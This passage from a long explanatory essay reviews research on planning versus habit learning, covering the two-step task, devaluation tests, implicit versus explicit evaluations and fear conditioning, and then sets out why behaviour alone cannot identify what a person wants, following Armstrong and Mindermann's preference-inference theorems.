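As a group, the 17 participants showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, and this effect depended on whether they had reached the usual pair. The effect of winning was clear in 14 people, the planning pattern in 10, and both in 7. The researchers also fitted a model that takes a weighted average of planned and stored values, as in the poisoned-cheese example. The median weight on planning was 39%, and this model explained the choices better than planning or stored values alone. The choices by themselves were enough to show this mixture. Brain scans during the task also showed signs of both processes.

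Gillan and colleagues gave both tests to the same 90 people. The participants played two simplified two-step games, one for gold coins and one for silver, and paid a cent for each choice. After 200 trials, the researchers told them that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind would be worthless. People who had planned more during the games were better at stopping play for the worthless coins (p = .003). Participants' tendency to repeat rewarded choices did not predict how well they stopped (p = .945). This suggests that people who fail a devaluation test may be planning too little, and don't necessarily have unusually strong habits.

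### Do participants understand the task?

The two-step task is complicated, and a participant may plan carefully with a mistaken idea of how it works. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare tested this by explaining the task through a story about magic carpets that fly to mountains. Given these full instructions, people relied mostly on planning, and much of the apparent influence of stored values disappeared. The opposite error is also possible, since simulations in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that under certain versions of the task, a purely model-free learner can produce the pattern researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

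Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain everything. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people to choose between coloured options that appeared at random on the left or right of a screen. They told participants that only colour affected the chance of a reward, and everyone had to pass a quiz before starting. Some participants also heard a story in which a wizard was buying coloured leaves for a potion.

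The researchers then looked at trials where neither colour had appeared on the previous trial. The previous result should not have affected these choices, but people were about four percentage points more likely to choose the same side again if it had just been rewarded. The story made little difference, and the effect persisted in another 158 people who practised over three days. People who relied more on location earned less. Ben-Artzi and colleagues also found the effect when they reanalysed Feher da Silva's data from 50 people who had been given story-based instructions.

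The 61% weight on stored values in the original two-step experiment may therefore be too high, because some of it could reflect poor instructions. But behavioural evidence also shows that people can understand a task perfectly and still learn values that they know to be useless. Similarly, the smoker doesn't need to be confused about cigarettes for the lighter to affect what she does.

### How the brain might choose between them

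A fixed weight is convenient for fitting data, but it doesn't explain why practice makes rats less flexible. Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain tracks how uncertain each estimate is and uses the more reliable one.

Planning is more reliable early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. Once the rat learns something new about the food, it can revise the planned value of every action that leads to it. With stored values, information moves back only one step at a time, which is why the smoker's lighter gained no value until the second evening. But each step of planning can add errors, while looking up a stored value does not. After long training, the stored value becomes more reliable for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food. Planning remains more reliable for entering the tray, which is only one step away. It also remains more reliable when there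 are two actions and two foods, because the rat has less experience of each.

Simulations of this rule reproduced the main findings from rats, including both exceptions. The match is qualitative, though, and depends on an assumed amount of error for each planning step, which no one had measured in rats.

In this version of the theory, the rat with the poisoned cheese uses whichever estimate is more certain, −5 or 10, and never computes a combined value of 1. A weight of 0.6 could still describe its average behaviour if planning controlled 60% of its choices. Daw, Niv and Dayan accept that a weighted average is also possible, and the available choice data often don't distinguish between averaging the estimates on every trial and switching between them from trial to trial.

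Another proposal is that the brain weighs the benefit of planning against the effort it takes. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool et al., 2017) models people who can use either process and choose between them this way. Suppose the effort of planning is equivalent to a loss of 0.5 for the rat, and there is a 10% chance that the cheese has gone bad. Planning would then save the rat from an outcome of −5 one time in ten, for an average benefit of 0.5, which just offsets the effort. If bad cheese were any rarer, the rat would do better to press without planning.

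The two proposals predict different responses to larger prizes. Making a prize five times larger doesn't make the chance of winning it any less certain, so arbitration by reliability gives no reason to plan more. Arbitration by cost and benefit does, provided that planning improves the chance of winning. In the original two-step task, planning hardly improves that chance, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes, so a participant who seems to rely on habit may just be avoiding effort that would bring little benefit.

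Other evidence suggests that effort matters. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* reports that people rely more on stored values when their mental resources are stretched or when accuracy brings little reward. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), people with greater working memory capacity, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, planned more in the two-step task (a correlation of .41). This correlation doesn't rule out arbitration by reliability, because people with better working memory may also make fewer errors when they plan.

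On either account, habits and planning are ways of pursuing the same rewards, but habits take less computation. Daw, Niv and Dayan contrast this with the idea in economics that impulsive or emotional processes interfere with a rational planner. If they are right, the rat at the lever is using a method that usually works but gives the wrong answer in this case, and it has no hidden desire for poison.

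### What brain lesions and scans added

Behaviour alone could not show that planning and habit are separate processes, because a single process that became less flexible with practice could produce the same results in the devaluation test. The evidence that they are separate came from rats with brain damage. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, an area deep in the brain, learn to press the lever fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, keep pressing for devalued food even after only moderate training. So each process can control behaviour when damage has disabled the other.

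Daw, Niv and Dayan also describe rats trained for so long that devaluation no longer affected them. Damage to the infralimbic cortex, a neighbouring area, made them sensitive to it again. The ability to plan must have survived the extra training, though an observer who saw only the lever presses would have had no reason to suspect this.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues scanned healthy people and measured blood-oxygen levels in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had associated with model-free learning and where activity tracks reward prediction errors. They expected the errors to be calculated only from stored values. But the signal also reflected planned values, more strongly in people whose choices showed more planning. The result is imprecise because the study had only 17 participants. Blood-oxygen levels also reflect several kinds of brain activity, so the researchers could not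 attribute the whole signal to dopamine, the proposed teaching signal for stored values. Still, the result suggests that planning and learning from reward are less separate than the lesion studies imply.

### Planning can change stored values

One way to connect the two processes is to let planning train the stored values. In DYNA, an algorithm from computer science, a learner replays past actions, predicts their results from what it now knows about the world, and updates its stored values as if it had just experienced those results. Suppose the rat, resting after its illness, replays pressing the lever and predicts that it will get poisoned cheese. If α is 0.5, the stored value falls from 10 to 2.5 and the combined value from 1 to −2, so the rat stops pressing even though the lever has never given it poisoned cheese.

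In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022) found evidence of something similar in people. The first-stage options in their two-step task were coloured shapes. They told participants that only the colour affected what came next, and asked them to rate how likely each shape was to bring a reward. Planning should have added no value to a shape, because shape predicted nothing. In the 26 people analysed, ratings of a shape rose after a reward, as model-free learning would predict, but they also depended on whether the reward had followed a usual or an unusual transition (p = .010). An ordinary model-free learner cannot produce the second effect, because it has no information about which transitions are usual.

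The researchers compare this to taking an umbrella out on a summer's day and being caught in heavy rain. Simple reinforcement would make you more likely to carry an umbrella in summer. If you know that summer rain is rare, you might instead become more inclined to carry one in winter, even though you hadn't done that and so had never been rewarded for it.

If planning can update stored values, an animal could pass a devaluation test without planning at the moment of choice, because it may have planned earlier and stored the result. Similarly, if the smoker repeatedly imagines the cough that follows a cigarette, she might lower the stored value of lighting up before she next sees the lighter. This is a prediction of the theory that the experiment with coloured shapes did not test.

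### Habits that store no values

A more radical objection is that habits may not involve values of any kind. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that many psychologists, from William James in 1890 onwards, have thought that habits form through repetition, whether or not the action is rewarded. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, turned this idea into a computer model. In its simplest form, each time the animal performs an action, the strength H of the habit changes as follows:

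H becomes H + α · (1 − H)

This rule resembles the one for a stored value, but it has no reward term. After a hundred presses, H is close to 1 whether the lever gave cheese, poison or nothing. The model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and also explains why people tend to repeat their choices in experiments even when repetition brings no benefit. On this view, the 10 in the poisoned-cheese example reflects only a tendency to press left over from training, not how much the rat used to enjoy cheese from the lever. An observer can't infer from this tendency what the rat wants now or wanted before.

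Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, tested a similar idea on seven data sets from 594 people. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each picture. They could keep the answers in working memory when there were only two or three pictures, but had to rely more on slower learning when there were six. Each picture had two wrong keys, so Collins could check whether people avoided a wrong key they had already tried.

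When there were few pictures, people avoided mistakes they had made before better than new ones, but with six pictures, they did no better in most of the data sets. In two data sets, the mistakes people made late in learning were ones they had previously made more often than the alternative mistake. A model that learns values from reward cannot easily explain this, because each failure should make the same mistake less likely. The best model combined a working memory that learned fast but forgot with a habit that slowly strengthened whatever the person had done, right or wrong.

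On its own, such a habit would never learn which key was correct. But Collins showed in simulations that working memory can train it. If memory leads someone to press the right key more often than the others, the habit of pressing that key grows stronger. This looks much like learning from reward, so many experiments could have mistaken one for the other.

These conclusions also come from behaviour, but some brain evidence supports them. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) cites evidence that dopamine in one part of the striatum signals the difference between the action an animal was expected to take and the one it took, regardless of reward. Neuroscience News' *Two Learning Systems in the Brain Reveal How Habits Are Formed* reports that mice with damage to this region did not form habits.

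Collins does not claim that people never store values. Learning from reward might matter more in other tasks, and later tests in which working memory can't help have given results that fit the standard theory. The findings of Ben-Artzi and colleagues are also hard to explain with value-free habits alone. Their participants returned to a location more often after a reward than after no reward, whereas a habit that ignored outcomes would have strengthened equally in both cases. Deliberate use of working memory also seems an unlikely explanation, since the effect was stronger in people with less working memory. For now, a model of human choice probably needs to include both stored values and repetition that ignores outcomes.

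### More than two processes

In 2020 Collins and Jeffrey Cockburn argued that dividing learning into model-based and model-free had become a distraction, because real decisions draw on many components that don't fit neatly into either category. Working memory, for example, responds quickly to outcomes, as planning does, but needn't involve looking ahead.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, measured how much the usual models leave out. In their task, 862 people repeatedly chose between four options whose payoffs drifted over time. The best conventional model, which combined stored values with a tendency to repeat or switch, predicted 60.6% of the choices made by people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. A neural network that could keep a much richer memory of past trials predicted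 68.3%.

The researchers then trained a network that could learn any update rule but could still store only one value per option and a separate record of the last action. Its accuracy was 60.8%, and the rule it learned was nearly the same as the conventional one. The conventional model's main problem was therefore its limited memory of earlier choices and rewards, not its update rule.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) suggests what that memory might contain. In a task of the same design, the latest reward replaced the value of the option a person had just chosen, as if she remembered only the last result. The values of the other options drifted towards an average of recent rewards. These updates predict that a large reward on the last trial encourages her to repeat her choice, but that large rewards before that encourage her to switch,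 because they have raised the values of the alternatives. A modeller who assumed one slowly learned value per option would take such a switch to mean that she liked the option she left less.

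## Do implicit preferences come from simpler learning than explicit ones?

In a speed test, a smoker who sees a picture of a cigarette has time to retrieve a stored value but hardly any time to work out what smoking would lead to. This suggests the hypothesis, linking psychologists' tests to the valuation processes of learning theory, that implicit evaluations come from stored values alone, while explicit evaluations also use planning.

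A modeller would gain a lot if this were true. From the choices of the rat with the poisoned cheese, an observer could recover only the combined value of 1. Suppose an implicit test could measure the stored value of 10 on the same scale, and the observer knew that planning had a weight of 0.6. Then:

planned value = (1 − 0.4 × 10) / 0.6 = −5

The observer could now see that the rat doesn't want poison. In the same way, a modeller could separate what the smoker has learned to feel about cigarettes from what she now thinks a cigarette is worth. But the calculation works only if the implicit test measures stored values and nothing else.

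### Laapians and Niffians

In *Model-free and model-based learning processes*, Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019) tested the hypothesis with a test related to the devaluation test. Participants played a game with two invented groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. In each of 20 rounds, they chose a member of one group, saw a horizontal or vertical bar, and then won or lost five points. For some participants, choosing a Laapian always led to the horizontal bar and a win, and choosing a Niffian always led to the vertical bar and a loss.

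Some people then watched 20 more rounds that showed only the bars and the points. The horizontal bar now brought a loss and the vertical bar a win. A participant who plans can work out that she should now choose Niffians, because Laapians lead to the horizontal bar and that bar now loses points. Her stored values stay near 5 for Laapians and −5 for Niffians, because she has not chosen either group since the reversal.

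The main study divided 1,740 participants among five versions of the game. The researchers measured explicit evaluations by asking people to choose the group that would win them points, and implicit evaluations with an IAT. Compared with people who had not seen the reversal, those who had seen it shifted their choices by 1.22 standard deviations but their IAT scores by only 0.09, which could easily be chance.

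Two smaller studies, with 245 and 369 people, gave the same result. Neither showing twice as many reversed rounds nor making the original wins and losses less predictable changed the IAT scores. Across the three studies, the average shift was 0.87 standard deviations for explicit evaluations and 0.03 (95% range −0.08 to 0.15) for implicit ones. Forgetting doesn't explain the difference, because the pattern was the same among people who remembered perfectly which group led to which bar.

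In another version of the game, participants kept choosing between the groups after the reversal and experienced the new results for themselves. Their IAT scores shifted by 0.42 standard deviations, so implicit evaluations were not simply hard to change. Stored values would also shift with this kind of experience.

Kurdi and colleagues used the hypothesis to explain other findings. For example, smokers' implicit evaluations of cigarettes depend on how long they have gone without nicotine. A smoker could learn one value for cigarettes when she is craving nicotine and another for when she has just smoked, which would look like planning without requiring it. They also re-examined a comparison of 17 ways to reduce implicit racial preferences. Five of the eight that worked gave people direct experience of Black people paired with something good, while eight of the nine that failed required more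 complicated reasoning, such as imagining another person's mind.

The other three successes relied on a story or verbal instructions, which should not affect stored values directly. The researchers suggested that these messages were simple enough to train the stored values almost at once. They may be right, but their explanation makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless someone can say in advance which messages are simple enough.

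### From social groups to pinecones

Benedek Kurdi later challenged his own conclusion. In *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) suggested that participants had come to see the Laapians as a group that wanted to help them. The points reversed when no Laapians were present, so a participant could still think well of them while knowing she would now lose points by choosing them. Planning might then favour the Laapians too, since people who want to help are worth more in the long run than a few points in a game. If both processes favoured the same group, an unchanged IAT score couldn't show which one had produced it.

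In the first of three preregistered experiments, 751 people played the original game and also reported how warmly they felt towards each group and how moral they thought it was. The reversal again changed which group people chose to win points, but not their IAT scores, warmth or moral judgements.

The 2019 studies had compared answers to two different questions. For the explicit measure, people said which group would pay, while the IAT measured which group seemed good to them. When both measures concerned liking, the gap between explicit and implicit evaluations disappeared. The moral explanation has less support. People rated the group that had first won them points as more moral by only 0.09 standard deviations, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis found the data almost as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

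In the second experiment, with 989 people, Melnikoff and Kurdi replaced the groups with objects that people were unlikely to judge morally. Participants tried to win a contest by growing a piglet. They chose pinecones or seeds to power a machine, which then dispensed food or water. Either food or water made the piglet grow, and the other made it shrink. After 20 rounds, some people learned that the next prize would go to the smallest piglet. Others learned that food and water had swapped effects. Both groups then watched ten examples that didn't show pinecones or seeds, and took an IAT comparing pinecones with seeds.

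The third experiment, with 832 people, used the same game but a different implicit measure, the Affect Misattribution Procedure. A picture of a pinecone or seed appears for less than a tenth of a second, followed by an abstract painting, and the participant says whether the painting is pleasant. People's feelings about the picture tend to affect their judgement of the painting. The score is the share of "pleasant" answers after one kind of picture minus the share after the other.

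A positive number in this table means people preferred the object that had originally made the piglet grow. Warmth is the difference between ratings on two 100-point scales.

| Change after the first game | Warmth, second experiment | IAT | Warmth, third experiment | Judgements of paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 0.38 | 29.3 | 0.21 |
| New goal | 8.9 | 0.22 | 7.7 | 0.03 |
| Food and water swapped | 5.8 | 0.21 | 11.4 | 0.03 |

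Both changes reduced the implicit preference, even though participants had not used a pinecone or a seed since learning of the changes. Ordinary stored values could not have changed without that experience. The results are also evidence against an alternative that needs less computation than planning, in which a learner stores where each action usually leads and looks up what that result is worth now. Such a learner would adjust to the new goal, but not to the swap between food and water.

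The IAT measures more than automatic reactions, because people also have to work out the right key and suppress the wrong one. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used the pattern of errors to separate these processes, and only the automatic part seemed to change. A participant who relied entirely on planning should have come to prefer the other object, but no measure in the table fell below zero. Stored values may have limited the change in both kinds of evaluation, or people may not have planned thoroughly.

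The experiments also don't show that moral judgements kept the IAT scores fixed in 2019, because the pig game differs from the original in other ways. A story about food, water and a hungry piglet is easier to remember than two bars and two invented names, and participants learned what had changed before they watched the examples. Melnikoff and Kurdi acknowledge that familiar materials may have made planning easier. A more direct test of the moral explanation would keep the pig story but replace the pinecones and seeds with two farmhands who choose what the piglet gets.

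### Planning before the test

A participant in the pig game could have corrected her stored values before the test by thinking through the new rules, as the rat did by replaying its lever press. Her score would then reflect planning even if she did none during the test. Melnikoff and Kurdi consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. In 2019, Kurdi and colleagues proposed a delay between the reversal and the IAT, which would give people more time to correct their stored values.

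*The role of causal structure in implicit evaluation* (2022) offers some support for the idea. In six studies with 4,836 people, two things appeared equally often with good or bad outcomes, but only one of them caused the outcomes. IAT scores differed between the two by 0.22 standard deviations, and stated evaluations by 0.28. But IAT scores did not reflect causal relationships that people had to work out by combining separate experiences. The proposed explanation is that implicit evaluations use values that already include causal information, without reasoning about causes on the spot. The pig game also required people to combine separate experiences, so the two sets of results are still hard to reconcile unless the game's story helped people do this in advance.

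It makes a practical difference whether planning happens before or during the test. After replay, the rat's stored value was 2.5 and its combined value −2. A test of stored values gives 2.5, and the observer can still recover the planned value:

(−2 − 0.4 × 2.5) / 0.6 = −5

Now suppose there has been no replay. The stored value is still 10 and the combined value is 1, but the test itself reflects an equal mixture of stored and planned values. It also gives 2.5, because that is halfway between 10 and −5. The same calculation now gives:

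(1 − 0.4 × 2.5) / 0.6 = 0

The observer would wrongly conclude that the rat is indifferent to poisoned cheese.

### Stored values in what people say they like

Stated attitudes are not a pure measure of planning either. In *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* (Hackel, Berg and colleagues, 2019), 65 people chose between financial advisers over 150 rounds. Each round offered one of two pairs of advisers. In each pair, one adviser always invested in a stock called Axiom and the other in one called Zephyr. The stocks' payouts drifted between 0 and 9 points.

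A participant who plans should respond to a large reward from an Axiom adviser by also favouring the Axiom adviser in the other pair, whereas one who relies on stored values will return only to the adviser who brought the reward. The choices showed both patterns, but planning was much stronger, with an average weight of 0.83.

Afterwards, participants rated how much they liked each adviser. Suppose Axiom is now expected to yield 6 points. Both Axiom advisers have a planned value of 6, but if a participant happened to choose one mostly on good days, that adviser might have a stored value of 7 and the other only 4. A participant who rated them only by the points they could get her now would like them equally.

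Planned values predicted people's ratings (p = .03). The evidence that stored values did too was less clear overall (p = .07), but they strongly predicted ratings among people who had relied on them more during the game. For people with a planning weight of 0.70, each standard deviation in stored value added 0.31 points on the seven-point liking scale (p = .002), while for those with a weight of 1 it added nothing.

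This result does not contradict Kurdi and colleagues, who had allowed for stored values in explicit evaluations, but it means that a modeller can't treat a person's stated liking as her considered view of what an option will bring. The study had only 65 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and some of them may have been grateful to an adviser or thought her more skilful. Still, the smoker's report that she likes a certain brand could come partly from past cigarettes that she would not give as a reason.

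### Automatic reactions to a threatened shock

If automatic reactions came only from stored values, bodily reflexes should be among the clearest cases. Psychologists often study fear by showing people two shapes and following one with an electric shock. They commonly measure skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, and the startle response, which is how strongly people blink at a sudden loud noise. Neither measure relies on self-report, but there were reasons to expect the two to differ. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* describes earlier work in which the drug propranolol weakened the startle response but left skin conductance and people's expectations of a shock unchanged.

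In *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*, Stemerding, Gerlicher and colleagues (2026) therefore predicted that skin conductance would follow planning and startle would follow stored values. They tested this in three experiments with 131 people. Each experiment had a phase in which the shock became weak or impossible, and the researchers looked at the next trial, before participants had experienced the change.

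When the researchers told people that the shock would now be weak, their skin conductance immediately stopped differing between the shapes, but their startle response, measured by blinking, was still stronger for the threatening one. When an experimenter removed the shock electrodes without explanation, the startle response again persisted, while the fall in skin conductance was inconclusive (p = .070). In the third experiment, the researchers also told people that they were no longer at risk of a shock. There was then no sign of a difference in startle between the shapes on the next trial, but the test of whether the difference had fallen was also inconclusive (p = .126).

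One explanation is that people in the second experiment weren't sure they were safe. Many said in interviews they had still half expected a shock, perhaps through the other electrodes. Even a small chance of pain might keep a defensive reflex going. The last phase is harder to explain with stored values alone. When participants learned that the strong shock was returning, or had the electrodes put back on, their startle responses rose immediately, before any new shock.

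The researchers also fitted a model that gave each measure a weight on planning. The average weights, 0.52 for skin conductance and 0.47 for startle, did not differ significantly. Once the researchers allowed for the number of parameters, a simple model in which responses changed steadily over time did better than the weighted model. The experiments give some reason to think that startle responds more slowly to information, but they give no reason to think that either measure isolates a learning process.

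### What a model can assume about implicit preferences

A software-level model can include both kinds of measure without deciding beforehand which process each one reflects:

implicit score = a · stored value + b · planned value + error

stated rating = c · stored value + d · planned value + error

The original hypothesis sets b to zero. The pig game results make this assumption unsafe for at least two implicit measures, unless all the planning took place before the test. The adviser results make it unsafe to set c to zero. A modeller therefore has to estimate these weights for each measure and, ideally, each task. Experiments that change an outcome without letting people experience the change are useful for this, because stored and planned values then differ.

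Modellers can still reasonably assume that direct experience of reward changes implicit evaluations, and that a conclusion is less likely to affect a fast response if the person has to work it out on the spot. But they shouldn't discount a reaction as a product of past rewards just because it is automatic. If the smoker recoils slightly from a picture of a cigarette, she may have had a bad experience with smoking, or she may have thought about the harm to her lungs so often that it now comes to mind unprompted.

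## Can behaviour alone show what a person wants?

Behaviour alone can't show what a person wants, even if an observer could predict everything she would ever do. Inferring her wants from her actions requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions, and different assumptions give different wants. For example, an observer who assumes that a rat is maximizing a single utility function might conclude that it likes the poisoned cheese it eats. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that without some such assumption, behaviour doesn't rule out any set of wants. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

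### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as two parts. Her reward function, R, gives a number to every action in every situation. Here it stands for what she wants, not for a training signal in her brain. Her planner, p, is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all her biases and limits. Her policy, π, is what she would do in every situation, including ones she will never face. The two parts explain her behaviour if:

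p(R) = π

The observer already knows π in full, as in the version of the problem that Christiano calls easy. Watching her for longer would add nothing, so the only remaining task is to work out p and R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. What the smoker does in the evenings is therefore compatible with wanting to quit, wanting to smoke or wanting something unrelated, such as to climb Everest.

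Suppose she smokes whenever a lighter is visible and never when it is hidden. The first three rows of this table use what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct mechanically from her behaviour. Each cell gives the reward for smoking, then the reward for not smoking.

| Reading | Lighter in view | Lighter hidden | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | does what she does, whatever the rewards |
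| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | takes the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | takes the action with the lower reward |
| Wants to quit | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | takes the higher reward, but smokes if she sees a lighter |
| Wants to smoke | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | takes the lower reward, but smokes if she sees a lighter |

All five readings predict the same behaviour every evening. On the indifferent reading she wants nothing. On the greedy one she is perfectly rational, and smokes or skips each cigarette as she wants. On the anti-greedy one she fails at everything, since she gets −1 each time when she could have had 0. The fourth row is how her friend sees her. The fifth reverses both the rewards and the planner of the fourth, so she would like a cigarette every evening but manages to have one only when she sees a lighter.

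How her friend should help depends on which reading is right. If she wants to quit, the friend should hide the lighter, and if she wants to smoke, the friend should leave lighters all over the house. If she is indifferent, the friend has no reason to do anything. On the anti-greedy reading, the friend should make her do the opposite of whatever she was about to do.

The strange readings have the same form as ordinary disagreements about what a person wants. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay about the theorem, describes someone who drinks coffee every morning. An observer might decide that he doesn't really want it and that drinking it is a mistake. The same person has never tried heroin, but if he did, he would act as if he wanted more. An observer could equally decide that he wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake. Most people would accept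 the first conclusion more readily, but his behaviour is no better evidence for it than for the second.

Manipulation raises the same question. Suppose an advert makes the smoker buy a packet she would not otherwise have bought. Her policy includes what she does after seeing the advert, so her behaviour could be read as showing that she wants cigarettes whenever she has just seen them advertised. It could also be read as showing that she still wants to quit and the advert made her act against that. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining the second case as one where somebody's action puts a person in a situation where she does badly by her own reward function. But to use this definition, an observer must already know her reward function.

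### Ambiguity that doesn't matter

Some ambiguity about wants is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four situations with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A rational agent would behave identically with either set of numbers in every possible environment. More generally, the reward functions R and αR + c represent the same wants for any positive α and any constant c.

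This is stricter than the rule for a simple utility function, where only the order of the numbers matters. Rewards add up over time, so the gaps between them matter too. Changing the 4 to a 10 would keep the order but could make it worth passing up several smaller rewards to reach the last one.

Other ambiguity matters, but experiments can remove it. If the smoker goes out onto the balcony every evening, she may want the cigarette or the view. A friend could find out by offering her somewhere else to smoke. Amin and Singh proved that if the observer can choose how actions lead to outcomes, and the agent always acts optimally, a small number of experiments can identify its rewards up to rescaling. The exception is that no experiment can rule out that the agent values everything equally, because any behaviour would then be optimal.

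The friend's experiment works only if the smoker is good at getting what she wants. If her planner might make any kind of mistake, every reward function can explain her policy, including what she does on the balcony and elsewhere. Changing "wants to quit" to "wants to smoke" multiplies the rewards by −1, which reverses their order, so it is not a rescaling.

### How badly a helper could do

An observer who can't tell what someone wants might still hope to find a safe way to help her. Suppose the friend decides on each of ten evenings whether to hide the lighter. If the smoker wants to quit, each evening with the lighter hidden is worth 1 to her and each evening with it in view is worth 0. If she wants to smoke, the values are reversed.

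If the friend hides the lighter on k of the 10 evenings, the total is k in the first case and 10 − k in the second. The best possible total is 10 in both cases, so the friend's regret, the shortfall from that best, is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. These add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Hiding the lighter on alternate evenings limits the regret to 5 in both cases, while hiding it every evening risks a regret of 10.

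Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the general version of this for a machine whose reward signal might be wrong in any way:

worst-case regret of any strategy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst strategy

The proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the reverse gives 1 − r wherever the original gives r. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals achievable over t steps under the original function. The machine's observations fit both functions equally well, so it must act the same way in both cases. If it earns G under the original, it earns t − G under the reverse, where the best possible total is t − m. Its regret, the gap between the best possible total and what it earns, is M − G under the original and G − m under the reverse. These add up to M − m, so the larger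 is at least half of that.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to inferring what a person wants, replacing the unknown fault in the signal with an unknown planner. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar result for a machine with no information about which of two states is rewarding. The machine can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the reward it could have gained.

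The bound describes only the worst case, so it doesn't mean that friends usually do harm. If the friend is 90% sure that the smoker wants to quit, hiding the lighter every evening has an expected regret of only 1. But the 90% can't come from her behaviour. Both readings predict that behaviour equally well, so observing it never changes their relative probability.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

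Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and by Occam's razor they should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. By this measure, the sensible reading of the smoker might be the simplest, because the degenerate pairs are too contrived.

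The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any correct pair can be. Suppose the shortest program for her whole policy is a million bits long, and each basic operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function, adds 100 bits. Applying any correct planner to its reward function gives her policy, so no correct pair can be shorter than about 999,900 bits. The indifferent pair needs only her policy, a short instruction to follow it whatever the rewards, and a reward function that is zero everywhere. That takes about 1,000,100 bits, at most about 200 more than the simplest correct pair. A similar argument covers the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

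Reversing a pair also adds very little complexity. A minus sign on the rewards turns "wants to quit" into "wants to smoke", and a second one on the planner cancels the first, so her behaviour stays the same. Even if Occam's razor ruled out every degenerate pair, it would hardly distinguish what she wants from the opposite.

In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so even a ten-bit difference makes the shorter explanation about a thousand times more likely. But differences this small depend on the programming language, so the choice of language may decide which explanation comes out as more probable. One reading is shorter in a language with a short command for "take the highest", but its reverse may be shorter in a language with a short command for "take the lowest".

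Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this dependence on the choice of language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Their results therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which the basic operations are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large.

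It is also unclear whether the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, because it has to specify how far a person falls short of her wants in every situation. For example, seeing the last digits of their social security number affects how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include the size of that bias for each product. The greedy pair doesn't need this information because it treats every action as correct. Armstrong and Mindermann add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive wants from behaviour, without success.

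These arguments are weaker than the theorems. The sensible pair is complicated, but so is human behaviour. If the smoker's mind contains something like wants and a faulty method of pursuing them, the shortest program for her behaviour might compute exactly those two things. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are built from it. A referee for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* raised a related objection, that the submitted version assumed without justification that the information about biases was complex, and set no upper limit on its constant. The referee later found the explanation of the assumption convincing. The published version presents the claim that sensible pairs are more complex as a conjecture.

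Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that used the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

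Physicists can usually ignore the difference between theories that make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Engineers could use it to design satellites just as well. The friend can't ignore the difference between "wants to quit" and "wants to smoke", even though they predict the same behaviour, because one is a reason to hide the lighter and the other is a reason to leave it out.

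### People agree about each other's mistakes

The result seems to conflict with everyday life, where people work out what others want all the time. Most people who saw the smoker throw away a packet and then search the bin for it would probably guess that she is trying to quit, and she might well agree.

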